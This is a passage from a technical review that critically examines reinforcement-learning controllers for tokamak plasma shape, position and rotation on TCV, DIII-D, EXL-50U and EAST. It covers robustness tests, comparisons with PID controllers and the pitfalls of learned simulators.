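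The same shot had more heating than the reference plasma used in training, and the policy did less well under these conditions. It kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. A plasma at higher pressure pushes outwards harder, so it takes a stronger field to hold its edge in place. The policy's total coil current was about 15% too low for this, and the plasma expanded. Subbotin and colleagues give no figure for the gap that remained between the plasma and the wall. Anyone scoring the run only by the position of the centre would have recorded a success, even though the gap to the wall protects the vessel.

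### From low pressure to high

The hardest test of the RL24 pair used RL24-2. Its reference shot was an L-mode plasma with short bursts of beam heating, but the team ran the controller in an H-mode plasma with 7.5 MW of continuous heating. In an earlier abstract for the same conference, Subbotin and colleagues put the normalised pressure (plasma pressure relative to magnetic pressure, adjusted for the machine's size, current and field) at 0.37 in the reference shot and 2.4 in the live one, about 6.5 times as high.

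The policy held the plasma, but with larger errors. The errors disappeared after the beams switched off 5 seconds into the shot and the plasma returned to L-mode. This is evidence against a drifting sensor or a poorly trained network as the cause, because either should have kept producing errors after the heating stopped.

The team then varied the beam power from zero to 7.5 MW to measure how errors depend on pressure. At normalised pressures below about 0.6 or 0.7, the RL24 controllers kept the shape and the centre within 2 cm of their targets. Above 2, the errors reached 3 cm in shape and 8 cm in centre position. The abstract describes these errors as close to the threshold at which training ended an episode, but the preprint gives that threshold as 16 cm, and 8 cm as the distance at which the reward falls to a tenth of its maximum. On either account, the policy was operating in a region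 that it had been trained to leave and had little practice in. RL24-1, trained from an H-mode reference, had smaller centre errors at high pressure, even though it had by far the fewest starting states.

Both RL25 controllers ran on the same day, in a second session. They kept the shape within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm, and their errors did not grow with pressure over the range tested. Changes in beam power had no visible effect on the plasma's centre or X-point, and neither did pellet injection, which adds small pieces of frozen fuel and abruptly changes the plasma's density and temperature. The pellet test went beyond training in one respect, because the simulated profiles never changed within an episode. Subbotin and colleagues do not report how much the pellets changed the density or pressure, so it is unclear how large a disturbance the controllers tolerated.

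The team credits the improvement to training at constant pressure, which let the policies learn to correct the Shafranov shift, the outward displacement of the plasma's centre as pressure rises. This explanation fits both the physics and the RL24 controllers' largest errors, which were in the position of the centre. But the RL25 controllers also had a different reference shot, fewer sensors and more varied starting states. To isolate the cause, the team could have trained two policies that differed only in how they treated pressure and compared them in simulation across the range from 0.1 to 2.4.

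### Errors across eleven shots

Subbotin and colleagues also collected statistics for the RL25 controllers from 11 shots with the same target shape and a plasma current of 1 MA. The statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each shot, so they measure how well the policy held a settled plasma but not how it responded to a disturbance.

| Quantity | Error in most cases |
|---|---|
| Boundary, average deviation (RL25-2) | under 1.2 cm |
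| Centre, horizontal | 0.25 cm |
| Centre, vertical | 0.5 cm |
| X-point, horizontal | 0.4 cm |
| X-point, vertical | 4 cm |

The conference paper gives the last figure as a maximum, and the preprint gives it as typical. Either way, the vertical error of the X-point is about ten times the horizontal one. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which moves the X-point and was not controlled in training. They note that the errors cluster around a particular value, and infer that the gap between simulator and machine limits the precision. If so, the error is a bias that will recur from shot to shot, and more runs of the same policy would measure it better but not reduce it. The vertical error also matters more than its share of the average boundary error suggests, because the X-point helps determine where the exhaust strikes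 the wall.

### Missing sensors

When Sorokin and colleagues ran their policy on DIII-D, 33 of the 114 magnetic sensors it could use were out of service. Training with 30% random sensor masking had prepared the policy for such gaps. A masked sensor's reading is fixed at its average value throughout the episode, and the policy receives no list of missing sensors.

The team simulated the loss of the 33 sensors that had actually failed and tested policies trained at four masking rates on all 120 plasma shapes used in training. The policy trained at 30% had an average boundary error of 4.1 cm. A policy trained with exactly those 33 sensors missing had an error of 3.4 cm, so preparing for unknown failures added 0.7 cm of error. The 10% policy averaged 5.4 cm. The 50% policy averaged 3.9 cm, the lowest of the four masking rates, but it lost the divertor shape completely for some targets, and the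 spread of its X-point errors was 15.4 cm, compared with 1.6 cm for the 30% policy. Sorokin and colleagues rightly preferred the 30% policy despite its slightly worse average.

One result makes it less clear that masking helped. To compare network designs, the team trained policies without masking and tested them with the same 33 sensors missing. The full design had a boundary error of 4.0 cm and an X-point error of 2.5 cm, as good as the policy trained with 30% masking (4.1 and 2.6 cm). This is more likely to be chance than a sign that masking did nothing for the one pattern of sensor failures that occurred on the machine and that a little masking made control worse. The paper reports eight training runs for four masking rates and four designs, which is one run each, and on TCV, policies trained with identical settings differed noticeably. Several runs per setting would show whether masking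 helps.

Its benefit should be clearer with other patterns of failure, so the team also kept only 11, 23, 37, 58 or 80 of the sensors, with five random selections for each number. With about half of the sensors left, the 30% policy's boundary error averaged 8.1 cm for random selections and 5.7 cm when the team kept the sensors that most influenced the network's estimate of the shape. Control with the random selections was poor, since an error of 8 cm earns a tenth of the maximum reward.

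The masking explains why. If each of 114 sensors is missing with a probability of 30%, an average episode lacks 34 of them, and about 95% of episodes lack between 24 and 44. The policy is therefore prepared for a fairly narrow range of sensor counts. Training practically never includes the loss of 56 sensors or a full working set, which has a probability of about 2 in a billion billion.

In the live DIII-D runs, an inspection before each shot identified the unavailable sensors, and the mask then stayed fixed until the shot ended. Sorokin and colleagues list masking during a shot as future work. Their live evidence therefore covers only sensors already known to be broken, each replaced by a harmless average value. A sensor that fails mid-shot may get stuck or drift, sending the policy a wrong value that looks like a measurement. The paper describes the method as working without explicit fault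 detection, but on DIII-D the inspection before each shot detected the faults.

### Extreme shapes and a second simulator

Sorokin and colleagues chose their 120 training shapes from more than 329,000 plasma states recorded at DIII-D between 2014 and 2020. During training, the target switched to another shape from the set every quarter of a second. A million training steps covered about 4,000 of the 14,400 possible pairs of starting and target shapes.

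They then tested it in simulation on a shape outside the training set and on four extremes of the range.

| Target shape in NSFsim | Boundary error (cm) | X-point error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape outside the training set | 2.01 | 1.69 |
| Lowest top | 4.97 | 3.06 |
| Highest top | 5.13 | 3.43 |
| X-point furthest inward | 3.52 | 5.34 |
| X-point furthest outward | 5.21 | 8.21 |

The unfamiliar shape was the easiest of the five to control, and easier than the average training shape. Error grew with distance from the middle of the range. At the extremes the power supplies run close to their voltage limits, according to Sorokin and colleagues, and DIII-D's wiring, in which several coils share a supply, restricts them further. Part of the error may therefore come from the machine and occur with any controller.

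The team also ran the policy in GSevolve, which connects directly to DIII-D's real control software, because a second simulator can reveal errors that don't appear in NSFsim. The table gives boundary and X-point errors, in centimetres, for the same targets in both simulators and on the tokamak.

| Task | NSFsim | GSevolve | DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape (shot 205576) | 4.02 / 1.03 | 4.50 / 2.76 | 3.41 / 6.91 |
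| X-point at 1.36 m (shot 205580) | 4.19 / 1.47 | 3.42 / 2.50 | 2.58 / 2.80 |
| X-point at 1.31 m (same shot) | 5.59 / 2.08 | 3.73 / 2.63 | 3.16 / 4.15 |

In all three cases, the boundary error was smaller on DIII-D than in the training simulator, NSFsim, but the X-point error was larger. GSevolve gave an X-point error between those of NSFsim and DIII-D each time. This was a useful warning that NSFsim underestimated the error, but GSevolve still missed most of the 6.91 cm X-point error in the first shot.

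GSevolve is also less independent of NSFsim than it appears. Subbotin and colleagues used GSevolve's model of the choppers, the devices that set the coil voltages, in their NSFsim training environment. If Sorokin's version still uses that model, a mistake in it would affect both simulators equally. Both simulators also assume the plasma is symmetric around the ring.

Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings may contain a constant offset, which EFIT's calibration corrects but the policy receives. This explanation is reasonable, but it fits their own data poorly. A constant offset should also have affected shot 205580, a closely matched plasma whose target centre was 2.5 cm away, yet the X-point error there was only 2.80 cm. An extra network output estimates the plasma's shape from the sensors, and its average distance from EFIT's boundary was 1.43 cm in the bad shot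 and 1.21 cm in shot 205580. That measure averages over eight points, so it could conceal a misjudged X-point, but it doesn't suggest that large input errors affected the policy. Adding an offset to the simulated sensors would be a quick test of the explanation.

The paper reports two live manoeuvres, but only one shows the policy following a change of target while it was in control. In that manoeuvre, during shot 205580, the X-point moved 5 cm inwards and its horizontal position followed the target closely. The total X-point error afterwards was 4.15 cm, so it must have been mostly vertical, the same weak direction as in the RL25 statistics. The other manoeuvre is a comparison of two shots whose targets for the plasma's centre differed by 2.5 cm. The plasma kept its divertor shape in both shots.

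### Does the training range mark the limit of trust?

Subbotin and colleagues propose using the randomised range as a safety boundary. They argue that randomisation "clearly defines limits" within which a controller performs with known quality. A power plant, which will run in only a few operating modes, could then treat everything outside those limits as a failure and activate its protection systems. The proposal is attractive because any safety case needs a stated operating range. The RL24 results give it some support, since control got worse as pressure rose above the range that training had mostly covered.

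The published training ranges do not show the limit that the experiments found. The RL24 table lists ranges for temperatures and ion charge that are wider than DIII-D's usual operation, so a strongly heated plasma could lie inside all of them and still have the normalised pressure at which the centre was 8 cm off target. The table does not list how long the training plasmas stayed at high pressure, which was what mattered. An engineer who had only these ranges would probably have cleared RL24-2 for the heated plasma.

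As on TCV, training probably covered the corners of its range thinly. Subbotin and colleagues report that a policy needed about 500,000 steps of 1 millisecond, which is only 500 full-length episodes, although early terminations would raise the number. If the program drew the six temperature and charge values independently and uniformly, all six would fall in the top quarter of their ranges in one episode out of 4,096, and 500 episodes would have about a one-in-nine chance of including at least one such case. The policy would therefore most likely never have trained in that corner, even though it is inside the limits.

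Control quality also varied inside the training range, as the extreme shapes and the RL25 controllers' vertical X-point error show. Outside the range, RL24-2 gradually lost accuracy but kept the plasma. A protection system that strictly followed the proposal would have ended that run. That may be the right choice in a power plant, but the edge of the training range did not mark where good control stopped or where control failed.

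Enforcing the limits would also require detecting in real time when the plasma crosses them. The preprint says that the relevant plasma properties are rarely accessible during a shot, and none of the published tests included a monitor for them. A few limits are easier to check. For example, each DIII-D policy works only with the coil-to-power-supply wiring it was trained for, which an operator can verify before the shot.

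For pressure, the live scan of beam power is a better basis for a limit than the training range, because it measured how and where the error grew. If 2 cm is the largest acceptable error, the limit for the RL24 controllers would be about 0.7 in normalised pressure, based on observed behaviour in a small number of shots. Next Step Fusion has moved towards a more demanding standard. *Robustness by design*, which it lists among its 2025 papers, argues that purely data-driven control cannot reach the robustness a fusion power plant needs. The paper calls for formal specifications of how the parts of a control system share responsibility and recover when a model fails.

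## What do comparisons with a conventional controller on the same tokamak show?

The TCV and DIII-D experiments measured how far a plasma strayed from its target under a learned policy. Anyone deciding whether to replace a working controller also needs to know how far the same plasma would have strayed under the old one. Xing and colleagues compared a PID controller with a learned policy on EXL-50U, first in simulation and then by having each control the same plasma in turn.

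### Rebuilding the plasma from recorded shots

The simulator treats the plasma as a rigid object that can move. Every 10 milliseconds it loads new equations computed from the recorded shot, so the simulated plasma's stability changes roughly as the real one's did.

The team checked the simulator by replaying two recorded shots under the operational PID rule. The height-signal factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier applied only to shot 17567, and shot 16911 needed a factor of 2.6 and weaker noise. The match shows that the simulator can reproduce a shot after the team has adjusted it to that shot, which is weaker evidence than predicting a shot in advance.

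Xing and colleagues compared all the controllers under the same imperfections, including a signal scale of 1.2, random noise and a delay of 1 millisecond, or ten control steps. They do not explain how the scale of 1.2 relates to the factors above 2 needed for the recordings.

The third controller was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). Its gains minimise a weighted sum of squared height errors and squared voltages in a model of the plasma. The team designed the LQR and trained the policy on shot 17567, then tested all the controllers on a simulation of shot 16235 without retuning them. Over 250 milliseconds, the target height rose by 50 mm, stayed there and returned to zero. This was a demanding test for the policy, which had trained only with a mid-height target.

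The team also tested the LQR and the policy with an added integral term like the one in a PID controller. The tracking score is the integral of t·|e|, where e is the height error and t is the time since the start of the test. A constant error e over a window of length T scores e·T²/2, so dividing a score by T²/2 gives the equivalent steady error.

| Controller | Tracking score (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Equivalent steady error (mm) | Settling time (ms) | Control voltage, root mean square (V) |
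|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 2.1 | 77 | 35.7 |
| LQR | 96.07 | 30.7 | never settled | 37.7 |
| Policy | 14.14 | 4.5 | 10 | 24.4 |
| LQR with integral term | 9.20 | 2.9 | 79 | 36.8 |
| Policy with integral term | 3.06 | 1.0 | 19 | 30.3 |

The plain policy used 32% less voltage than PID, but its tracking score was twice as bad. It got within 5 mm of the target almost immediately and then kept a small offset, while PID took longer to settle but ended up closer. The score favours PID here because it gives little weight to early errors, and an unweighted average might have ranked the two differently. With the integral term, the policy's tracking score was less than half of PID's (lower is better), and it still used 15% less voltage.

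Xing and colleagues describe the policy's accuracy in simulation as comparable to PID's, which overstates the accuracy of the plain policy and understates that of the version with the integral term. Their chart also rescales each measure so that the best value scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Because the LQR tracked so poorly, the twofold difference between PID and the plain policy becomes at most 0.08 on that scale.

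The PID rule in this comparison also differs from the one that runs the machine. The team checked the simulator with the operational rule, which has an integral time of 0.4 milliseconds. For the comparison they used 5 milliseconds, which makes the integral term 12.5 times weaker, and they filtered the derivative term. They give no reason for these changes. The changes could have helped or hurt PID, and the table does not show how the operational rule would have scored.

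The version with the integral term also ran on simulations of four shots, including the training shot, with tracking scores from 2.0 to 3.1. This supports the claim that one fixed policy can handle several plasmas from this machine, if the simulator represents the differences between them.

### Two controllers in one shot

The policy took over control more than ten times on the real machine and kept the plasma stable each time. For seven of these shots, Xing and colleagues compared the operational PID controller from 450 to 550 milliseconds with the policy from 550 to 650 milliseconds. The average height error was typically 1 to 5 mm under both controllers, and the policy used less voltage in all seven shots.

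The paper does not make clear whether the live policy had the integral term. It calls this policy the RL controller, the name it gave the plain policy in the simulations, but later refers to "the integral compensation used here", so it is uncertain which row in the table of simulated results the live result should match.

Comparing the controllers within one shot removes many sources of doubt, because both worked with the same vessel, coils and sensors, and with a plasma that had the same history. It also avoids the differences between shots, which can be considerable in tokamak plasmas.

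Medical researchers use a similar design, the crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* describes a complication in analysing these trials called a period effect, a systematic difference between the earlier and later periods that the treatments don't cause. Trial designers guard against it by randomising which treatment each patient receives first.

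On EXL-50U, PID always ran before the policy. If the flat part of a shot becomes easier to control as it goes on, for example because currents induced in the vessel wall die away, whichever controller ran second would need less voltage. All seven shots favoured the policy, which would happen by chance only once in 128 tries if the two controllers needed equal effort and the two windows were equivalent. So the saving is probably real, but it could come from the controller, the later window or both.

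Existing data could help to separate these explanations. PID normally controls the whole shot, so the team could compare its voltage in the same two windows of similar shots without a takeover. Any drop from the first window to the second would show how much of the saving comes from timing. Running the policy before PID in some takeover shots would be a stronger test, and would also show how well the policy controls a plasma that PID has not just settled.

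According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, a crossover design suits conditions that stay stable throughout the trial. A plasma in the flat part of a shot roughly meets this requirement, but one whose current is changing does not. The first treatment should also leave no lasting effect. Here PID did leave one, because it handed over a plasma already near mid-height, which favors the policy. But the policy's window also includes any disturbance from the handover, which counts against it.

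The windows were also short. A complete failure of vertical control would probably show up within 100 milliseconds, because an uncorrected displacement would grow about 22,000-fold in that time even at a growth rate of 100 per second. But a slow drift, like the growing error in the shaped-reward shot on TCV, could easily go unnoticed.

The team gives no rule for choosing the seven shots from the larger set. The others may have been left out for an innocent reason, such as different takeover times. But the small PID errors indicate that PID was already doing well in most of the seven. The 5 cm oscillations of divertor plasmas that motivated the work would mean an average error of about 16 mm, far above the 1 to 5 mm in these windows. The comparison therefore shows that the policy can match PID where PID works well, but not whether it would do better where PID struggles.

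Xing and colleagues caution that their comparison is "not a simultaneous A/B test". A simultaneous test is impossible on one plasma, because only one controller can command the coil at a time.

### When the plasma current fell

In shot 20177, the policy had control from 550 to 750 milliseconds. For the first 100 milliseconds, the plasma current was nearly constant and the plasma stayed close to mid-height. Then the current began to ramp down, the plasma drifted from mid-height, and its oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the plasma and the model used in training, and conclude that the policy will need a more robust design or some way to adapt during a shot.

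A ramp-down changes the control problem in several ways. As the plasma current falls, the remaining current tends to concentrate towards the centre. *On the timescales of controlled termination of tokamak plasmas* (2026) finds in simulations of TCV and ITER that faster ramp-downs increase this concentration. It recommends making the plasma less elongated during the ramp-down to keep it vertically stable. Xing and colleagues do not report which plasma properties caused the trouble in shot 20177.

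The scored window for this shot ended at 650 milliseconds, just as the ramp-down began, so the seven-shot comparison leaves out the worst part of the policy's performance. This is defensible because the comparison needs similar conditions in both windows, and the team does show the ramp-down. But PID was not in control during the ramp-down, so this shot can't show whether it would have coped better. Running PID and the policy through the same ramp-down in two closely matched shots would test this.

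The LQR also ran on the machine, in shot 19727, for 600 milliseconds that included the rise of the plasma current. The height varied with a standard deviation of 0.62 cm. Xing and colleagues decline to rank it against the policy because the two shots had different currents and lengths of control.

### One shot for each controller

A second group on EXL-50U, which shares several members with the first, compared a policy with PID in different shots. The policy in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) receives the errors in plasma current, horizontal position and height, and sets the voltages on the central coil and five pairs of outer coils 1,000 times a second. It was too slow for vertical stabilisation, so a conventional PID loop handled this in both shots.

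In shot 12204, the policy kept control for 650 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues compared the policy with PID in shot 12165 over the period from 500 to 800 milliseconds.

| Measure | PID (shot 12165) | Policy (shot 12204) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position, average offset | 16 mm | 5 mm |
| Horizontal position, standard deviation | 5.2 mm | 3.6 mm |
| Plasma current, average offset | 5.8 kA | 5.9 kA |
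| Plasma current, largest offset | 19.4 kA | 32.1 kA |

The policy held the horizontal position better than the PID controller, but its largest error in current was two-thirds greater. With one shot for each controller and no measure of how much PID shots differ from one another, the comparison cannot show whether these differences come from the controllers or from variation between shots. The PID controller's 16 mm offset is also surprisingly large, since its integral term should remove steady errors. The result may therefore reflect the tuning of that loop as much as any limit of PID control.

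Guo and colleagues also state that the policy reduced the mean squared error in horizontal position by 41%, from 1.49×10⁻³ to 8.82×10⁻⁴ m². These values correspond to root-mean-square errors of 3.9 and 3.0 cm, which exceed the largest errors in their table (2.8 and 1.7 cm), so the two sets of figures cannot describe the same period. The mean squared errors in the table give a reduction of 83%.

The policy shifted current from the coils that mainly control the plasma's height to those that mainly control its horizontal position. Guo and colleagues warn that this may reduce the margin for vertical stability in more demanding plasmas. A comparison of horizontal position and plasma current would not reveal any such reduction, because the PID loop was still controlling the height. The policy was trained on plasmas resting against a limiter and could not fully sustain divertor plasmas.

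### Isoflux control on EAST

EAST, a tokamak in Hefei, China, has superconducting coils that sit far from the plasma and have overlapping effects, which makes the plasma's shape harder to control. *Robust control design for multi-input multi-output plasma shape control on EAST tokamak* (2020) describes the isoflux scheme that EAST routinely uses for shape control. The plasma's boundary is a surface of constant magnetic flux, so engineers choose points the boundary should pass through, and the controller, normally a set of PID loops, tries to make the flux at each point equal to the flux at the X-point.

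Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced those PID loops with a neural-network policy in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, a poster presented at an International Atomic Energy Agency conference in Chengdu. The network receives the errors at the present time step and the previous 20, because the magnetic field from the coils takes more than 20 milliseconds to penetrate the vessel fully. They trained it on simulated 250 kA plasmas with random pressure disturbances.

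The tests on EAST were live. PID controlled each plasma for the first 3 seconds and then the policy took over.

| Shot | Boundary error (cm) | X-point field error (millitesla) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152246 | 2.13 | 2.06 | Protection system ended the shot after 2.06 s of policy control |
| 152727 | 0.96 | 13.4 | Coil overcurrent while the plasma current was decaying |
| 152845 | 2.18 | 7.12 | Completed the shot |
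| 153336 | 5.15 | 4.32 | Held a plasma at 350 kA |

In shot 152246, the current in one coil exceeded its safety threshold of 12.5 kA, which Wang and Wang had not foreseen in training. Without retraining the network, they rescaled the X-point error it receives and filtered out the error's slow component. Later shots lasted longer, but the X-point error grew. That trade-off makes sense, since a policy that no longer receives a persistent error will not keep driving the coils to correct it.

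Wang and Wang claim in their abstract that their policy tracks plasma shape better than PID, but their table of errors covers only the policy. Each shot began under PID control, so the data to compare the two controllers within a shot probably existed, at least for the part of the PID phase after the plasma had reached a steady shape.

The abstract also claims that the policy resists magnetic disturbances and keeps the X-point field within 0.2 millitesla of its target. Wang, Wang and colleagues' synopsis illustrates this with a simulated run with randomly varying plasma pressure. In the live shots, the X-point field errors were 10 to 67 times larger than 0.2 millitesla. The best live evidence for tolerance is the run at 350 kA, 40% above the training current. The policy kept the plasma stable, but the boundary error was more than twice that of any other shot.

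A more recent simulation study for EAST shows another use for a conventional baseline. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to raise the plasma current and form a divertor shape, then tested it on 1,024 target combinations. The policy formed the divertor in at least 98% of cases with target currents below 300 kA, but in only 59% of cases above that. Below 300 kA, it held the divertor to the end of the run in only about 73% of cases.

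Adishchev and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller can track targets more accurately, and they intend the policy for planning shots rather than running them. They believe its failures at high current occur because the machine cannot reach those targets without extra heating. Trying a well-tuned conventional controller on a few of the failed cases would test this, because any success would show that the target was reachable and the policy was at fault.

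## What changes when the simulator is itself learned from past shots?

The shape and position controllers described so far mostly learned in simulators built on the equations of magnetism and force balance. Physicists have no equally fast and trustworthy equations for how a plasma spins, how quickly it loses heat or when its magnetic surfaces tear. Several teams have therefore fitted a neural network to the records of old shots, trained a policy inside that network and tested it there before the live run. Zhu, Li and colleagues report in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications in Tokamak Controlled Nuclear Fusion* that learned models need little computation, but their errors build up over long predictions, they obey physical laws only loosely, and their ability to generalise is limited.

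### From old shots to a simulator

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Kaga and colleagues (2026) wanted to control how fast a DIII-D plasma rotates at each distance from its centre. Rotation affects the plasma's stability and how well it holds heat, but conventional controllers regulate only the average rotation.

The team took about 18,000 past shots and kept the steady part of each, which lasts about four seconds. Every 20 milliseconds, the records supply 25 numbers for the state of the plasma and 12 for the actuators and other settings. A neural network learns to predict the next state from what came before:

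next state ~ Normal(μ, σ²), where μ and σ depend on the states and actions so far

μ is the average prediction and σ is the size of the random variation around it. The team trained the network to predict μ accurately, then adjusted only the part that produces σ. To simulate a shot, a program draws a next state from this distribution, feeds it back into the network with the policy's next action, and repeats. Simulating four seconds takes 200 repetitions, and an error in any of them carries over into later ones.

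A single network's predictions don't show where its data are sparse, so the team trained 25 networks, each on a different random resample of the records (bootstrapping). Their predictions tend to diverge more where the records are sparse. Each training episode uses one network picked at random, so the policy has to work on 25 versions of the tokamak. This serves the same purpose as parameter randomisation, without anyone having to choose ranges for physical quantities.

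Sonker and colleagues state that the method assumes the tokamak's true dynamics lie within the range the 25 networks span. Resampling cannot guarantee this, because it reveals only errors that differ between networks. Suppose each network's error has a part common to all 25 and an individual part, each with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the networks shrinks the individual part to 1/√25 = 0.2 but leaves the common part, so the average's error still has a standard deviation of about √(1 + 0.04) ≈ 1.02. The disagreement between networks reflects only the individual part. Anything that all the networks lack adds to the common part. For example, none of them includes the delay between a command and the actuator's response, so in that respect the real machine lies outside their range.

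### How a policy exploits the model's errors

The records of past shots contain only the actions that operators and conventional controllers chose. If operators had almost always raised beam power and torque together, the records would show rotation rising with both, but not which of them caused the rise. A policy that can set power and torque separately might pick a combination nobody had tried, where the network's prediction is little more than a guess.

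Training searches for whatever scores well in the learned model, so it tends to favor plans whose scores are too high. If 1,000 plans are equally good in reality and the model scores each with an independent error of standard deviation 1, the top-scoring plan is the one with the largest positive error, and its score will be about 3.2 too high on average. Researchers call this model exploitation. Testing the chosen plan in the same model repeats the same error. A policy's good performance in the model it trained in is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the real device, even when the model fits its data well.

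Some training methods guard against this by deducting reward wherever the networks disagree, or by keeping the policy close to recorded actions. Sonker and colleagues compared 13 training methods on simulations of three past shots. PPO, a standard algorithm they used without any such penalty, had the lowest tracking error, at 29.5. Two cautious methods had errors of 32.1 and 33.0, and others had errors as high as 91.4. The team concluded that penalties made the policies too cautious, and chose PPO for the tokamak.

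But the comparison took place inside the learned model. The cautious methods use a penalty to protect against the model's errors, and a test that uses the model in place of the tokamak contains no such errors. The penalty therefore restricted these methods without being able to help them. The ranking shows which method best optimises the model, and it could be different on the machine.

### What preceded the live run

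The final test before deployment used the same 25 networks but averaged their predictions at every step instead of following one network for a whole episode. Averaging gave the most accurate predictions on test data. This test checks whether the policy depends on how the networks are sampled, but any error they share remains in the average.

The team also added random noise to the policy's inputs during training, raising its level until performance in the test environment began to fall, and settled on a standard deviation of 0.1. This procedure finds how much noise the policy can tolerate in the model, which may have little to do with how much the real inputs differ from the simulated ones.

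On DIII-D, the profiles used in training differed a good deal from those the live policy received. The training profiles came from Zipfit, which fits smooth curves after a shot. The live ones came from RTCAKENN, a neural network that estimates profiles in real time, with more noise. Sonker and colleagues had old RTCAKENN data, since they tried to fit a model to it and found that noise and variations in the signal kept the model from learning well. They could have compared the two reconstructions of the same shots and trained the policy with realistic differences between them. Noise that averages zero doesn't prepare a policy for an estimator whose values are consistently too high or too low.

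### Shot 203022

The paper presents one live run, shot 203022, in which the policy took over at 1.5 seconds and the target profile dropped at 3 seconds. The policy sharply increased the gas flow into the plasma and slightly reduced the torque. Rotation fell towards the target, but a steady offset remained. The team says the extra gas alone was too little to explain the fall, and suggests that a brief disturbance may have pushed the plasma into a state of slower rotation, where it stayed.

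The target changed again at 4.5 seconds, but the new one nearly matched the plasma's existing profile, so this step tested little. Rotation near the centre then jumped for reasons the team could not find, and came back towards the target at about 5.2 seconds without the policy contributing. Since the plasma's rotation could change this much by itself, a comparison shot with the actuators held constant would have helped show how much of the earlier fall the policy caused.

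When the team simulated the experiment afterwards, the policy tracked its targets well. They attribute the difference from the live experiment mainly to the profiles coming from two different sources. That is probably part of the explanation, but the live profiles they plotted came from RTCAKENN, which also supplied the policy's inputs, so the policy received the offset as an error and did not remove it. Like the 2022 TCV policies, it had no running total of past errors. The offset suggests that the real plasma needed different actuator settings from the simulated one.

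An earlier conference abstract by the same team, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation and Density Profile Control in Tokamaks*, mentions "initial shots" and calls the rotation control successful. The 2026 paper describes "promising" results from a single shot and does not report the results of the others.

During the session, the team had trouble with the neutral beams and with the gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves. In the paper's closing lessons, they recommend training policies to cope with partial failures. They also suggest using the accurate after-shot profiles to guide training while giving the policy only the data that will be available live.

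The most serious problem is that the data span more than a decade, during which upgrades changed how DIII-D responds. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025), by several of the same researchers, had already warned that such changes cannot be neglected. Sonker and colleagues write that bootstrapped models capture some of this variation, "but not fully". This weakens their assumption that the 25 networks span the true dynamics, because each resample mixes shots from all years and the networks therefore tend to represent a blend of the machine before and after its upgrades.

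### Good forecasts and poor control

A natural check on a learned model is how well it forecasts recorded shots. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better forecaster also produces a better controller. A failure on EXL-50U prompted the test. A learned model had followed a recorded trajectory for 1,314 steps, and a policy had stayed within tolerance in simulation, but in live shot 10311 the plasma drifted after the handover from PID.

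A controlled experiment used the physics simulator FGE in place of the tokamak. FGE generated four datasets, and learned models were fitted to each. For each dataset, a policy was trained in the model fitted to the most data. Every policy then ran unchanged in FGE under six conditions, for up to 400 milliseconds.

| Data used to fit the model | Forecast error (relative units) | Runs completed, of 6 | Average run length |
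|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.829 | 4 | 88.5% |
| Varied plasma properties | 0.708 | 5 | 99.0% |
| Varied current targets | 0.654 | 5 | 94.7% |
| Both varied | 0.381 | 5 | 90.5% |

The model with the smallest forecast error produced a policy whose worst run ended after 43% of the planned time, while a model with nearly twice the error produced one whose worst run reached 94%. Shi and colleagues trained only one policy for each entry and ran it once per condition, so the order of the bottom three rows could be due to chance. The result still shows that a good forecast score does not guarantee good control.

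A held-out test can also mislead. When the team enlarged the narrow data set from 500 to 5,000 simulated runs, the error fell from 0.345 to 0.135 in familiar conditions but rose from 0.960 to 1.060 in unfamiliar ones. Testing only on held-out runs from familiar conditions would have shown steady improvement.

Shi and colleagues then trained a second policy in each model with random disturbances added to its actions. These policies completed 5 of 24 runs, compared with 19 for those trained without disturbances. Sonker and colleagues added noise to the inputs instead and tuned its level, so this result does not apply directly to their work. But it does mean that training with noise cannot count as evidence of robustness until the policy is tested outside the model.

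### Holding out the newest shots

Operators often repeat nearly identical shots within a session. If a team sets aside a random tenth of its records for testing, many of the test shots will have near-copies in the training data, and the model will look better than it is. Holding out the most recent shots is a harder test and closer to the real task, because a policy always runs after the recorded shots, on a machine that may have changed since.

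In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) learned a simulator from DIII-D data, using 15,534 shots and keeping the newest 10% for testing. Their policy set beam power and torque to control normalised pressure and the difference in rotation between two magnetic surfaces. On the newest shots, the model explained 46% of the variance in pressure and 33% on average across all outputs. Its uncertainty estimates were also too narrow. The team partly blamed real differences between the newer and older shots, which a random split would have hidden.

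They also built a second set of models to evaluate policies, fitted to both the training and test shots. This showed that one training algorithm's policies generalised worse than PPO's. But the two sets of models shared most of their data. The team also trained the final policies in the second set, which left only some reserved shots for choosing between those policies.

Char and colleagues describe three live shots. In shot 191614 they used no feedback and instead applied a fixed beam power and torque found by searching the model. The plasma reached the pressure target, but the rotation difference fell short of its target. This shot is a clean test of the model because feedback could not correct its mistakes. In shot 191611 the policy followed rising pressure targets but overshot the last one and began to oscillate, and then the plasma disrupted. The team later found a bug that made the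 beams change power by more than the policy requested. In shot 191616 the policy tracked the rotation difference poorly.

The team had no time to run DIII-D's existing pressure controller for comparison, but thought it would probably track more reliably than the learned one. When they replayed shot 191611 in the model, many simulated plasmas never reached a normalised pressure of 2.5, one of the targets. They compared the real shot with the three highest-scoring simulations out of 100, which matched its beam power fairly well but did not oscillate. An ensemble with a wide spread will usually contain a few runs that resemble the real shot, so a match chosen afterwards is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

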